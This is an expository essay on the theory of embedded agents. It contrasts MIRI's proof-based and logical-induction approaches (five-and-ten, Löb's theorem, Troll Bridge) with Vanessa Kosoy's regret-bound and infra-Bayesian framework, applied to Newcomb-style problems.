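# Learning theory or logic as the basis for a theory of embedded agents: Vanessa Kosoy's case and the replies from MIRI

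## What goes wrong when an agent reasons about its own choice by proof?

An embedded agent is part of the environment it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is any program running on a machine it can affect. Most formal theories of choice instead describe an agent that stands outside the problem and feeds decisions into it. Since the early 2010s, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that studies the theory of safe AI, have looked for a theory of embedded agents, and much of that work used formal logic. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the same problem, argues that the theory should start from learning and from regret bounds, which are proved limits on how much reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment. She bases her case partly on the problems with the logic-based agents.

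The usual contrast to an embedded agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI exchanges actions, observations and rewards with its environment through fixed channels. It considers every computable environment, weights the program q for each one by 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI is not itself computable, so it is larger than anything it reasons about and is never one of its own hypotheses. An embedded agent is smaller than its world. It has no clean input and output channels, there may be copies of it elsewhere, and its own action is one more fact about the environment.

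That is where logic came in. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will output exactly one action, so to ask what would happen if it output another is to ask about a logical impossibility. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, saw proof search as one way to give the question a meaning: take the source code of the world and of the agent, assume that the agent's program outputs a certain action, and see what payoff follows. Such a proof covers every copy of the agent, and nobody has to mark in advance where the agent stops and the world begins. An agent that chooses by searching for proofs of what follows from each of its possible actions is a proof-based agent. Nobody proposed to build one. The aim was an exact statement of what a good decision is, and Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes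 pure deduction as a simplification for ease of analysis. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the family of theories from which these agents came.)

### The five-and-ten problem

A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and the agent may take one. It cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the situation as two programs, each with access to the source code of both:

```
A():  for a limited time, look for proofs of
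          (A()=5 → U()=x)  and  (A()=10 → U()=y)
      if some proof has x > y, output 5
      if none does, output 10

U():  output whatever A() outputs
```

The universe U() pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. If the time limit on the proof search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to find no proof and the agent to default to the $10.

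The reason is Löb's theorem, a result from 1955 about formal systems that can express claims about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write □X for "X is provable". Then, for any statement P,

□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that P is true if provable, then it can prove P. Ideally, a system could prove in general that whatever it proves is true, but it can prove this for a given P only when it can already prove P.

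Now let P be the statement "if A()=5 then U()=5, and if A()=10 then U()=0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent's search turns up the proof. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent outputs 5.
2. When the agent outputs 5, the universe outputs 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because A()=10 is false and an implication with a false "if" part always holds. So P is true.
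3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the source code of the two programs, and PA can go through them too. It therefore proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
5. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

The reasoning contains no logical error, and further thought will not change the result, because P is a true theorem. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem a spurious counterfactual, which is a provable statement of the form "if I did this, that would follow" that holds only because the agent does not do it.

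The argument depends mostly on step 1, which moves from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it". Classical Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but this agent stops searching after a while, so step 1 assumes that the limit is high enough for the proof of P to fit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources. Benson-Tilsen avoids the issue by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given statement has a proof of any length.

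The order of the search matters too. A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that to establish step 1, the agent must prove that no contrary proof ends the search earlier, which it generally cannot do. Benson-Tilsen had already noted that the corresponding steps in his own derivation require the agent to know its search order. If those steps were always available, the agent could prove by the same route that it takes the $10, and PA would contradict itself. The program above avoids the objection because it acts on any proof that favours 5, ignores all others, and takes 10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this asymmetry is slightly a cheat. A fairer agent would act on the first proof it found about both bills, and if it tried short proofs first it would take the $10, since the genuine proof is very short. But if U() is replaced with a convoluted program that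 gives the same outputs, the genuine proof must work through the convolutions while the spurious one bypasses them, which makes the spurious proof the shortest. Whether a proof-based agent fails can therefore depend on a detail of the theorem prover that has nothing to do with the money.

Every version of the problem involves a poor translation of "if" into logic. The sentence "A()=10 → U()=0" says only that either the agent does not take the $10 or the payoff is 0. Once the agent takes the $5, that sentence is true, and it would also be true with 10 or a million in place of 0. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, remarks that in this sense a different action would have made Santa appear. A counterfactual must single out one outcome to guide a choice, and material implication, the logician's "if", does not. Soares and Fallenstein give an example that involves no Löbian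 loop. Suppose a proof-based procedure is asked which of High, Medium and Low is the best action for a program that always outputs Low. It can prove that the program does not output Medium, and therefore that outputting Medium leads to the best outcome on the list. If it considers Medium before High, it will recommend Medium. Probability theory has the same problem, because the expected payoff given an action of probability zero is 0/0.

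People can hold equally absurd beliefs about what they will not do. Someone sure of taking the $10 may think "I'd have to be blind" to take the $5. That belief is harmless because it is about the worse option, while the agent's absurd belief is about the better one.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev's post gives the best-known fix, which he worked out with Vladimir Nesov. The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. Otherwise it looks for a proof of each action's payoff and takes the action with the highest one.

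Suppose the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Then it never proves "the agent does not take the $10", because the agent would respond by taking the $10 and the theorem would be false. It also never proves that taking the $10 yields 0. From the code of U() alone it proves that taking the $10 yields 10, and the two results together would imply that the agent does not take the $10, which the system cannot prove. That leaves only the correct payoffs, so the agent takes the $10.

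Benson-Tilsen shows that for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, nothing but this rule is guaranteed to work. The rule need not be a separate line of code, since an agent has the same protection if it first looks, for every action, for a proof that the action leads to the best conceivable outcome. He does not much like the rule, because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge and it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule. If the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, the natural analogue of the rule may only give the untaken action an infinitesimal probability.

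The rule can fail when the agent has no oracle. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's post *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant notes that the rule comes from a setting where the agent has every consequence of what it has proved. A theorem prover with gaps might miss "I take 5" but prove "I take 5 and 1+1=2", and complete the Löbian loop that way. The agent also can't avoid the problem by ignoring proofs about its own action. Garrabrant imagines a twin with the same source code and a checker that pays both of them nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove that the twin takes the $5, and from there that taking the $10 would earn nothing, without using a theorem about itself.

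### Random exploration

Real hardware fails, so no agent can be quite certain what it will do, but this uncertainty does not solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent 95% sure of being in a five-and-ten problem can run the whole argument inside the 95%. A little doubt makes the conditional expectations well defined, but it does not make them sensible. Suppose an agent always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits. It expects turning right to go with insanity and all the disasters insanity brings. If that is why it turns left, something is wrong with its reasoning.

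A better approach is for the agent to try the other action. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each action at random with some small probability ε, and over many similar rounds it gathers evidence about what each one does. The agent must be unable to predict which rounds are exploratory, or it will treat them as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

Random exploration is risky because some actions are irreversible. An agent with no reset button may explore its way into shutting itself off. A subtler problem is that an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a matter of course. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a candidate for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the candidate's source code. Exploration would show the candidate only the result of a one-off random theft, which may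 be good, since the interviewer could not have predicted the theft or may see no point in punishing a fluke. A settled disposition to steal would lose the candidate the job.

### Logical induction

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, observe that the dominant theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, meaning that the agent can carry out every relevant computation. An omniscient agent that knows its own code also knows its own action, so assuming omniscience may have been the mistake. MIRI's main tool for avoiding this assumption is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

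Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents is a probability of one half. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time makes unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited sum. It follows that the inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit, and that it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, if there is no quick way to work the digit out. But most of the guarantees are asymptotic, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that the algorithm is not for making decisions.

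An agent can make decisions with a logical inductor by taking the action with the higher expected payoff, conditional on taking it. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) constructs an inductor that leads this agent to take the $5 every day when it faces the five-and-ten problem daily. One trader begins with most of the money in the market. It buys conditional contracts, which are bets that are void if their condition fails, and uses them to keep the expected payoff of taking the $5 at 5 and that of taking the $10 at something lower, such as 0. The agent therefore takes the $5. The trader's bets on the $5 were accurate and its bets on the $10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The market corrects false beliefs by bankrupting the traders who hold them, but a trader can't lose money on a bet about an action the agent doesn't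 take.

This is a worst case, since Garrabrant shows only that some inductor behaves this way. A commenter on the post adds that an inductor would handle this example if it respected propositional logic and gave probability 1 to whatever has a proof. That helps only where the payoffs are provable, though, and induction was meant to handle cases where they are not. It is also not enough for the market to give a positive probability to the agent taking the $10, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes it.

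Adding exploration back works here, and the agent settles on the $10 in all but a fraction of about ε of the rounds. Garrabrant then changes the payoffs so that the agent gets a modest reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one for being predicted to take the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, and neither can foresee an exploratory round. The prediction in those rounds is therefore the same whichever bill the agent takes, so the evidence from them always favors the $10. The agent converges to taking the $10 and forgoes the large reward.

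### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski (2019) uses Löb's theorem to argue against the repairs themselves, drawing on results he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge and 0 by staying put. It maximises expected payoff, but it also plays a probabilistic form of chicken, in which it crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing. A troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule, and the agent then loses 10.

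Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10 but crosses anyway. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better, so the clause must have fired, and the bridge does blow up. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to −10, and it doesn't cross. It would give up the 10 even if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain of the explosion rather than weighing it as a risk.

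Exploration does not help the agent if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. Demski reports that an exploring agent built on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), an earlier post, says more tentatively that a variant of logical induction whose probabilities jump to 100% on proof "probably converges to failure", while the standard version has a loophole that appears to allow crossing.

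How much this counts against exploration is debatable. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) makes the fair point that some analogue of the troll plausibly defeats almost any agent. Demski partly agrees. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and doesn't use proofs, may never learn to cross if every exploratory attempt ends in an explosion. But if it initially expects a high enough reward from crossing, it crosses, gets the reward of 10, and keeps crossing.

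## Why does Kosoy start from learning instead of logic?

The reinforcement learner that crosses Demski's bridge doesn't need a theory of what "if I crossed" means. Kosoy starts from agents of this kind, though she has ties to MIRI. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo introduces her as an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes *Embedded Agency*, with *Logical Induction* as bonus material.

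Kosoy first described her agenda in 2018 and updated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Its goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She defines intelligence as the ability to make choices that promote one's goals in an environment one does not fully know. On that definition, a proof-based agent that starts with the source code of the universe avoids much of the problem.

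Kosoy wants such a theory for the sake of safety. Researchers could use it to prove, within a mathematical model, that an AI design pursues the goals its designers intended, which would leave only the model's assumptions in doubt. She compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol can still fail if a user chooses a birthday as a password. She also wants experiments, but thinks that without a theory it is very hard to know whether their results carry over to new algorithms and larger scales.

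### Regret

Let an agent follow a policy π, a rule that picks each action from what the agent has seen so far, for T rounds in an environment μ. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards, its regret is

Reg(π, μ, T) = max_ρ E[r₁ + … + r_T | ρ, μ] − E[r₁ + … + r_T | π, μ],

where E is the expected value and ρ ranges over all policies. The first term is what an agent that knew μ from the beginning could expect to earn. A regret bound limits the difference for every environment in a stated class.

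A bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. With a bound of √T, for example, the agent loses at most 100 over 10,000 rounds, or an average of 0.01 per round, and at most 1,000 over a million rounds, or an average of 0.001 per round.

Kosoy usually works with discounted rewards, in which a reward n rounds away counts for γⁿ of its value, with γ a little below 1. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, writes the condition that regret vanishes as

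lim_{γ→1} (1 − γ) · ( max_ρ E[Σ γⁿrₙ | ρ, μ] − E[Σ γⁿrₙ | π, μ] ) = 0.

The weights γⁿ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns each sum into a weighted average. The limit runs over increasingly patient agents rather than over time for a single agent. In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy explains that if an agent cares mostly about the next thousand years, its success a million years from now hardly matters.

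This standard differs from AIXI's because it requires a bound to hold in every environment of the class. AIXI does best on average over its prior, the weights it gives environments before seeing anything, but it need not do well in any particular one. Kosoy's example is an agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell. It never lifts the arm, so it never learns otherwise. The five-and-ten agent is in much the same position, since its false belief is also about an action it does not take.

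Kosoy has other reasons for wanting guarantees of this kind. One is that there is only one universe to do well in, so a good average over imaginary universes does not explain success in this one. She also proposes that learning a fact means behaving optimally given that fact, so a regret bound describes what an agent can learn and how fast. Finally, humans write code and design rockets even though evolution selected them for gathering berries and running away from lions. She takes this only as a hint that some general guarantee is behind human intelligence.

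### Learning a model and deciding with it

Decision theorists, at MIRI and in philosophy departments, usually take a model of the world as given and ask how an agent should use it to choose actions. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would bring about, and evidential decision theory by what they would be evidence for. Kosoy, commenting on Finnveden, calls this approach confused because it assumes that one can separate learning a model from using it to make decisions.

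Kosoy argues that a model's type signature, a programmer's term for the kind of inputs and outputs a thing has, is meaningful only together with an algorithm for learning models of that type. Causal diagrams and probability tables are two such types. An arrow in a causal diagram, for instance, means something to an agent only if some course of experience would lead the agent to draw it. Once the learning algorithm is fixed, decision theorists have much less left to argue about, because the algorithm already determines what the agent's "if I do this" refers to.

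She illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, the standard example of a Newcombian problem, in which the environment responds to a prediction of the agent's choice. In the usual version, a predictor called Omega puts $1,000 in a transparent box, and puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will take the opaque box alone. The agent then takes either the opaque box or both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both because Omega has already filled the boxes, while evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box.

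Now suppose the agent plays repeatedly against an Omega that is always right. A simple reinforcement learner keeps a running average of what each choice has earned. Taking both boxes earns it $1,000 and taking one earns it $1,000,000, so after trying each it settles on taking one box. If Omega is right only with probability p, one-boxing earns 1,000,000p on average and two-boxing earns 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p), so one-boxing is still better whenever p is above 0.5005.

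The learner resembles a causal decision theorist because it considers what each action leads to. But it learns that taking one box makes the money appear, which is physically false yet consistent with every reward it receives.

Kosoy writes that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing here, but this claim is too strong without further assumptions about Omega. If Omega can't foresee random exploration, an agent that usually one-boxes gets $1,001,000 when it randomly takes both boxes, so two-boxing starts to look better, as in Garrabrant's example. Later in the exchange, Kosoy distinguishes between predictors. If Omega learns from the agent's past choices, a sufficiently patient agent learns that consistent one-boxing gets the box filled. If Omega only analyses the source code and ignores what the agent does, she expects the agent to end up taking both boxes.

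Her argument also gives her a reason to set some puzzles aside. In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin and, if it lands one way, asks the agent for money. If it lands the other way, Omega pays a large prize, but only to an agent that would have handed over the money when asked. Kosoy can't see how any agent could learn from observation what Omega would have done in a case that did not occur, and she is not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve the problem. If the agent can commit in advance, though, it can check Omega's rule.

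### Requirements before mechanisms

In discussion with Demski, Kosoy has said that he focuses on what happens inside an algorithm, while she focuses on what requirements it satisfies. She trusts the requirements more because, she argues, people can only speculate about how intelligent agents work, but they should be able to explain what an intelligent agent is, since something made them want to study it. She uses particular algorithms mostly to prove that some guarantee is achievable, and is willing to discard them afterwards. Impossibility results are stronger under this approach, because if no policy can meet a bound, then no agent can, whether it uses neural networks or a theorem prover.

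Kosoy's requirement concerns only reward, but an agent can use a model of its environment to meet it. Her own proofs use posterior sampling, in which an agent keeps probabilities over possible environments, draws one at random and follows the best policy for it.

Kosoy has also compared learning theory with the formal logic popular at MIRI. She says that learning theory starts from natural requirements for an agent, while the logical approach usually starts from an ad hoc logic-based model of one. Learning theorists can analyse how much computation an agent needs, whereas the logical models are often intractable or uncomputable. Learning theory also studies finite or observable objects, and she considers it a philosophical error to use infinite and unobservable ones. It emphasises induction, while the logical approach emphasises deduction.

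This describes the proof-based agents well, and some of them need a halting oracle. It is less fair to logical induction, because Garrabrant and colleagues began with the requirement that no efficient trader can exploit the prices and then found an algorithm that meets it. Kosoy presented the contrast as her past view and added that some of her newer models had turned out to have suggestive parallels with logic.

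### Five-and-ten as a repeated choice

A repeated version of the five-and-ten problem, which is not an example from Kosoy's writing, shows what a regret bound excludes. If an agent faces the two bills 1,000 times, it earns $5,000 by always taking the $5 and $10,000 by always taking the $10, so always taking the $5 gives it a regret of $5,000. Over T rounds that regret is $5T, which grows linearly, so an agent with a sublinear regret bound on this problem cannot always take the $5.

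The bound forces the agent to explore. For example, the class might contain two environments, one where the $10 bill pays 10 and one where it is worthless. An agent that always takes the $5 sees the same thing in both. Its regret is zero if the $10 bill is worthless and 5T if it is genuine. Since the bound must hold in both environments, the agent has to take the $10 at some point. An agent that tries each bill once and then keeps to the better one has a regret of exactly 5 in either environment, however long the game lasts.

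If the bill is genuine, that one trial refutes the hypothesis that the $10 pays 0. Garrabrant's trader could keep betting on its false conditional because the agent never tested it, whereas here the bound requires a test.

This does not cover a choice that comes only once. The growth rate of regret doesn't measure how well the agent does in a single round, and an agent that takes the wrong bill has no later round in which to use what it learned. Proof-based agents were meant to get this case right by reasoning from the source code, and Demski presses the point against Kosoy. She accepts part of it. In 2018 she called it unsatisfactory that most known regret bounds have a trial-and-error form, because a learner with a model should be able to extrapolate. She wrote that one would expect a superintelligent AI to get some very large tasks right the first time. She hoped to get better bounds by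 using structure in the world, such as the separation between fast and slow processes.

### Traps

A trial that can lose at most $5 is cheap, but a trap is an irreversible loss that an agent can cause while it is still learning. Kosoy gives an example in which traps make any useful regret bound impossible. An agent must choose between actions A and B, each of which leads to a state it can never leave. In one environment, A leads to the bad state and B to the good one, and in the other environment it is the reverse. The good state gives a reward of 1 per round and the bad state gives 0. Over T rounds, an agent that picks A with probability p has an expected regret of pT where A is bad and (1 − p)T where B is bad. Whatever p is, the larger of these is at least T/2. So no class that contains both environments has a sublinear regret bound, and the class of all computable environments, which AIXI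 uses, contains both.

Embedded agents are especially exposed to traps, because the hardware they run on is part of the world. Kosoy treats any event that destroys the agent or changes its code as a move into a state it can't leave. It is not obvious how an agent could learn to anticipate such an event, since it can't use the experience afterwards. Other agents also create traps, because they remember what the agent has done to them.

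Whether something counts as a trap depends partly on how one describes the uncertainty. Suppose there is a single environment in which a fair coin decides whether A or B is bad. The agent's prospects are the same as before, but now even the best policy can only guess, so guessing has zero regret. Regret measures how much the agent loses by not knowing which environment it is in, and excludes losses from randomness within that environment.

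Kosoy answers a possible objection that regret bounds are the wrong standard for a world with traps, and that an agent should simply act on a good prior, as AIXI tries to. Humanity, for example, did not need to try a nuclear war to know that it would be bad. She replies that "learning" means only that the true environment is unknown at first, and that an agent that samples from its beliefs need not try what those beliefs already rule out. She adds that a good average over a prior would not explain why intelligence works so well in this particular world. Acting on a prior is also computationally hard. Where there are traps, even approximating the best policy for a given prior is NP-hard, including when there are only a few deterministic hypotheses, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method.

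Her earlier answer was delegation, in which the agent sometimes hands control to a human adviser and learns from the adviser which actions are safe. She admits that this may only shift the problem, since it leaves open how humanity avoided traps. She speculates that humanity lives in a fairly forgiving environment, where a small group can hardly ruin everything, and notes that this is not encouraging when it comes to AI.

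The 2023 update also proposes that an agent could begin with actions it knows to be safe, use them to discover other safe actions, and aim to match the best policy that uses only actions it can discover in this way. With a rich prior, such discovery would be approximate at best. The update also suggests looking for efficient algorithms that come provably close to the best policy for a given prior. Another proposal is a metacognitive agent, which can run programs and learn from their outputs, and so could do much of its learning where mistakes rarely cause lasting harm. A reader commenting on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* thinks people already do something similar when they find the safest experiment relevant to a suspected danger, then become more or less cautious depending on the result. The reader notes that this works only in a universe regular enough for a model to predict its traps.

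Assuming that an environment has no traps would still not guarantee a good bound, even if the environment is also simple to describe and easy to move around in. In Kosoy's password game, the agent earns a reward only after typing a secret string of binary digits, and a wrong guess sends it back to the start. Nothing is irreversible, and a 40-digit password takes only 40 bits to describe, but an agent that guesses needs about 550 billion attempts on average.

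### Worlds too large to model

A regret bound covers only the environments in its class, which may not include the real one. Learning theorists call a setting nonrealizable when the agent's hypotheses don't include the true environment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy named embedded agency as one of the questions that run into this obstacle. An agent generally has to be able to simulate a hypothesis to plan with it, so its hypotheses must be simpler than the agent, but an embedded agent's world is not simpler than the agent.

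Other agents raise the same difficulty. If Alice tries to predict Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates her, she gets stuck in an infinite loop. AIXI can't model another AIXI either, because the other AIXI is also uncomputable. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoided this problem with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about agents that use the same device. But many such oracles exist and every agent has to use the same one, so *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that someone must in effect have coordinated the agents' designs. Omega raises the difficulty too. The simple learner didn't need a model of Omega because averages were enough, but a general guarantee for Newcombian problems has to cover environments that the agent can't simulate.

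Learning theorists have a well-developed treatment of nonrealizable prediction, in which the learner only has to do about as well as its best hypothesis. Much less is known about agents whose actions change what happens next. For them the corresponding bound would have the form

regret ≤ (a sublinear term) + c · T · (distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis),

where c is a constant. Zanette and colleagues proved a result of this kind in a restricted setting. But the last term is linear, so an agent whose every hypothesis is far from the truth gets little from the guarantee, and an embedded agent may well be in that position. Kosoy's own approach is to change what counts as a hypothesis. An incomplete model fixes some features of the environment and leaves the rest open, so it can be true of a world that the agent could never simulate, and infra-Bayesianism grew out of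 this idea.

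## How does infra-Bayesianism handle predictors and embedded agents?

Kosoy and Alex Appel represent an incomplete model as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. The matching set contains every distribution that puts 0 in the even places, whatever it puts in the odd ones. The hypothesis is still true if the odd bits follow a rule that no computer could work out. The sets must be closed and convex, meaning they include their own boundary and every mixture of their members. Kosoy took them from imprecise probability, a branch of decision theory where they are called credal sets. In infra-Bayesianism, they are a learner's hypotheses.

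A Bayesian could average over the set, but the result is a single distribution that makes definite predictions about the odd bits. In a later AXRP interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy considers an agent whose hypotheses all get the odd bits wrong. This agent can also fail to learn the rule for the even bits. It scores each hypothesis on the whole sequence, so one with the wrong rule for the even bits can score best because it happens to guess the odd bits better.

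Vinayak Pathak, a learning theorist, asked when being unable to simulate its hypotheses actually hurts a learner. In his example, a hidden rule labels every graph with the size of either its largest clique (a group of points that are all joined to each other) or its largest independent set (a group in which no two points are joined). No efficient method is known for computing either number in general. Yet the learner can tell the two rules apart with one query. It submits a graph of n points that are all joined to each other, which is labelled n under the first rule and 1 under the second. Pathak concludes that the difficulty of learning must depend on the whole class of hypotheses, not on how hard each one is to compute. He grants that his example uses a different notion of learning from Kosoy's. His learner only has to identify the rule, while an agent whose reward depended on labelling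 new graphs could know the right rule and still be unable to apply it. The true rule is also one of the two candidates, so the example doesn't show what happens when every candidate is wrong.

### Worst-case reward and regret

Let H(a) be the set of distributions over outcomes that hypothesis H allows after action a, and let r(a, o) be the reward for action a and outcome o. An agent that believes H chooses the action with the best worst case:

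a* = argmax_a min_{P ∈ H(a)} E_P[r(a, o)].

For example, an urn holds 100 red and black balls, and the agent knows only that between 40 and 60 of them are red. A bet that pays $100 on red is worth $40 to this agent, and so is the same bet on black. A Bayesian must value the two bets at $100 in total. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) notes that people usually value bets on an urn of unknown composition below the same bets on an urn known to be half red.

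Write V_H for the worst-case reward of the best action under H. The regret of a policy π over T rounds is then

Reg(π, H, T) = T · V_H − min_θ E[r₁ + … + r_T | π, θ],

where θ ranges over every environment that stays within the limits set by H. Such an environment may change over time and react to what the agent has done. One can picture an adversary choosing θ, but the adversary only stands for whatever the agent can't predict.

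Kosoy illustrates this with a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. A fixed but unknown average number of residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema. How they divide between the two depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. A hypothesis fixes the total and leaves the division open, and the agent has to do about as well as the best timing would against the worst division.

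This standard is weaker than the usual one, which compares the agent with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy (2025) defend the change in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* by showing that, in some environments of this kind, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. They also point out that the agent is less pessimistic than it looks. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since each describes only part of the world. An agent with low regret for all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees.

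Pathak proposed another use for credal sets. One could keep ordinary environments and ordinary regret, and use a credal set only to express uncertainty about which environment is the real one. The real environment would still have to be on the agent's list. Kosoy replied that the proposal did not address nonrealizability at all, and Pathak agreed that he had lost sight of the original goal.

### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

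Worst-case choice seems to go wrong when there is a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent's hypothesis allows the opaque box to be full or empty regardless of what the agent does. Taking only that box then guarantees nothing, while taking both boxes guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes both.

Kosoy and Appel's first remedy was the Nirvana trick. The hypothesis contains one environment for each policy that Omega might have predicted, and the agent receives an infinite reward if it ever departs from the predicted policy.

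| Rule | Agent takes | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Plain | both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Nirvana | one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Nirvana | both | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the Nirvana trick, the agent takes one box. It looks only at the lowest entry in each row, so the infinite rewards affect its choice only by preventing a wrong prediction from being the worst case. The trick resembles playing chicken with the universe, where an agent that can prove it won't take an action takes it at once. But the chicken rule governs what the agent does, while the Nirvana trick is part of a hypothesis, which the agent can hold alongside others.

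*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gets the same result without infinities. It lets the probabilities of all outcomes add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction, such as a perfect predictor being wrong. The agent minimises its worst-case loss, and a contradiction adds no loss. A learner with this model among its hypotheses can keep its regret low in a repeated Newcomb's problem only by settling on taking one box.

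### XOR blackmail

A simple reinforcement learner can already learn to take one box, but XOR blackmail is harder for it. In this problem, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict what the owner will do, sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay.

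An owner who always pays gets the letter in the 99% of rounds without termites, and loses

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

per round on average. An owner who always refuses gets the letter only when there are termites, and loses $10,000. Paying never saves the house. Evidential decision theory pays all the same, because once the letter has arrived, paying is a sure sign that there are no termites. Causal decision theory refuses.

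In the 2019 thread under Finnveden's post, before infra-Bayesianism had its name, Kosoy explained how a learner with incomplete models would handle a repeated version. She compared two models:

- Φ₁: an infestation has probability 0.01, whatever the agent does about the blackmail.
- Φ₂: if the agent pays, there will be no infestation.

Φ₂ is false as a claim about physical causes, but nothing the agent observes will contradict it, since no one who paid has had termites. However, Φ₂ guarantees less than Φ₁. Under Φ₁, an agent that refuses loses $10,000 per round on average, however often letters come. Φ₂ does not specify whether a letter will come. If none comes, the agent has nothing to pay and the termites may arrive anyway, so Φ₂ guarantees only that the loss will not exceed $1,000,000. The agent must do at least as well as its best guarantee, which is a loss of $10,000. If it always pays,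 it loses $990 more than that per round, so its regret grows linearly, reaching $990T after T rounds. It therefore has to refuse in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Kosoy describes Φ₁ as saying that the probability of termites is the same whether or not a letter arrived, but an owner who gets a letter and pays never has termites. The 1% can be true only as a rate over all rounds, with the connection between letters and termites left open.

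### Predictions about situations that never arise

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see whether the million dollars is in the box before it chooses. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* analyzes three versions of this problem.

In the first, Omega leaves the million-dollar box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes if it saw that box empty. The best policy is to take only that box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. The infra-Bayesian agent finds this policy. If Omega wrongly predicted that the agent would take both boxes, the agent would see the empty box, take only that one, and so contradict the prediction.

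In the second version, Omega fills the box only if it predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing it full. The best policy takes one box when it is full and earns $1,000,000. But if Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both, the box is empty, so the agent cannot prove Omega wrong and no contradiction arises. The agent can guarantee itself only the $1,000 from taking both boxes when the million is missing, whatever it would have done with a full box, so it has no reason to prefer the better policy.

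Pseudocausality separates these cases. It requires that outcomes not depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero under its own policy. More exactly, there must be an optimal policy π* such that any policy that matches π* in every situation it actually encounters is also optimal. The second version violates this condition. An agent that would take both boxes if it saw that both were full never sees them full, so it matches the optimal policy in every situation it encounters, but it earns $999,000 less.

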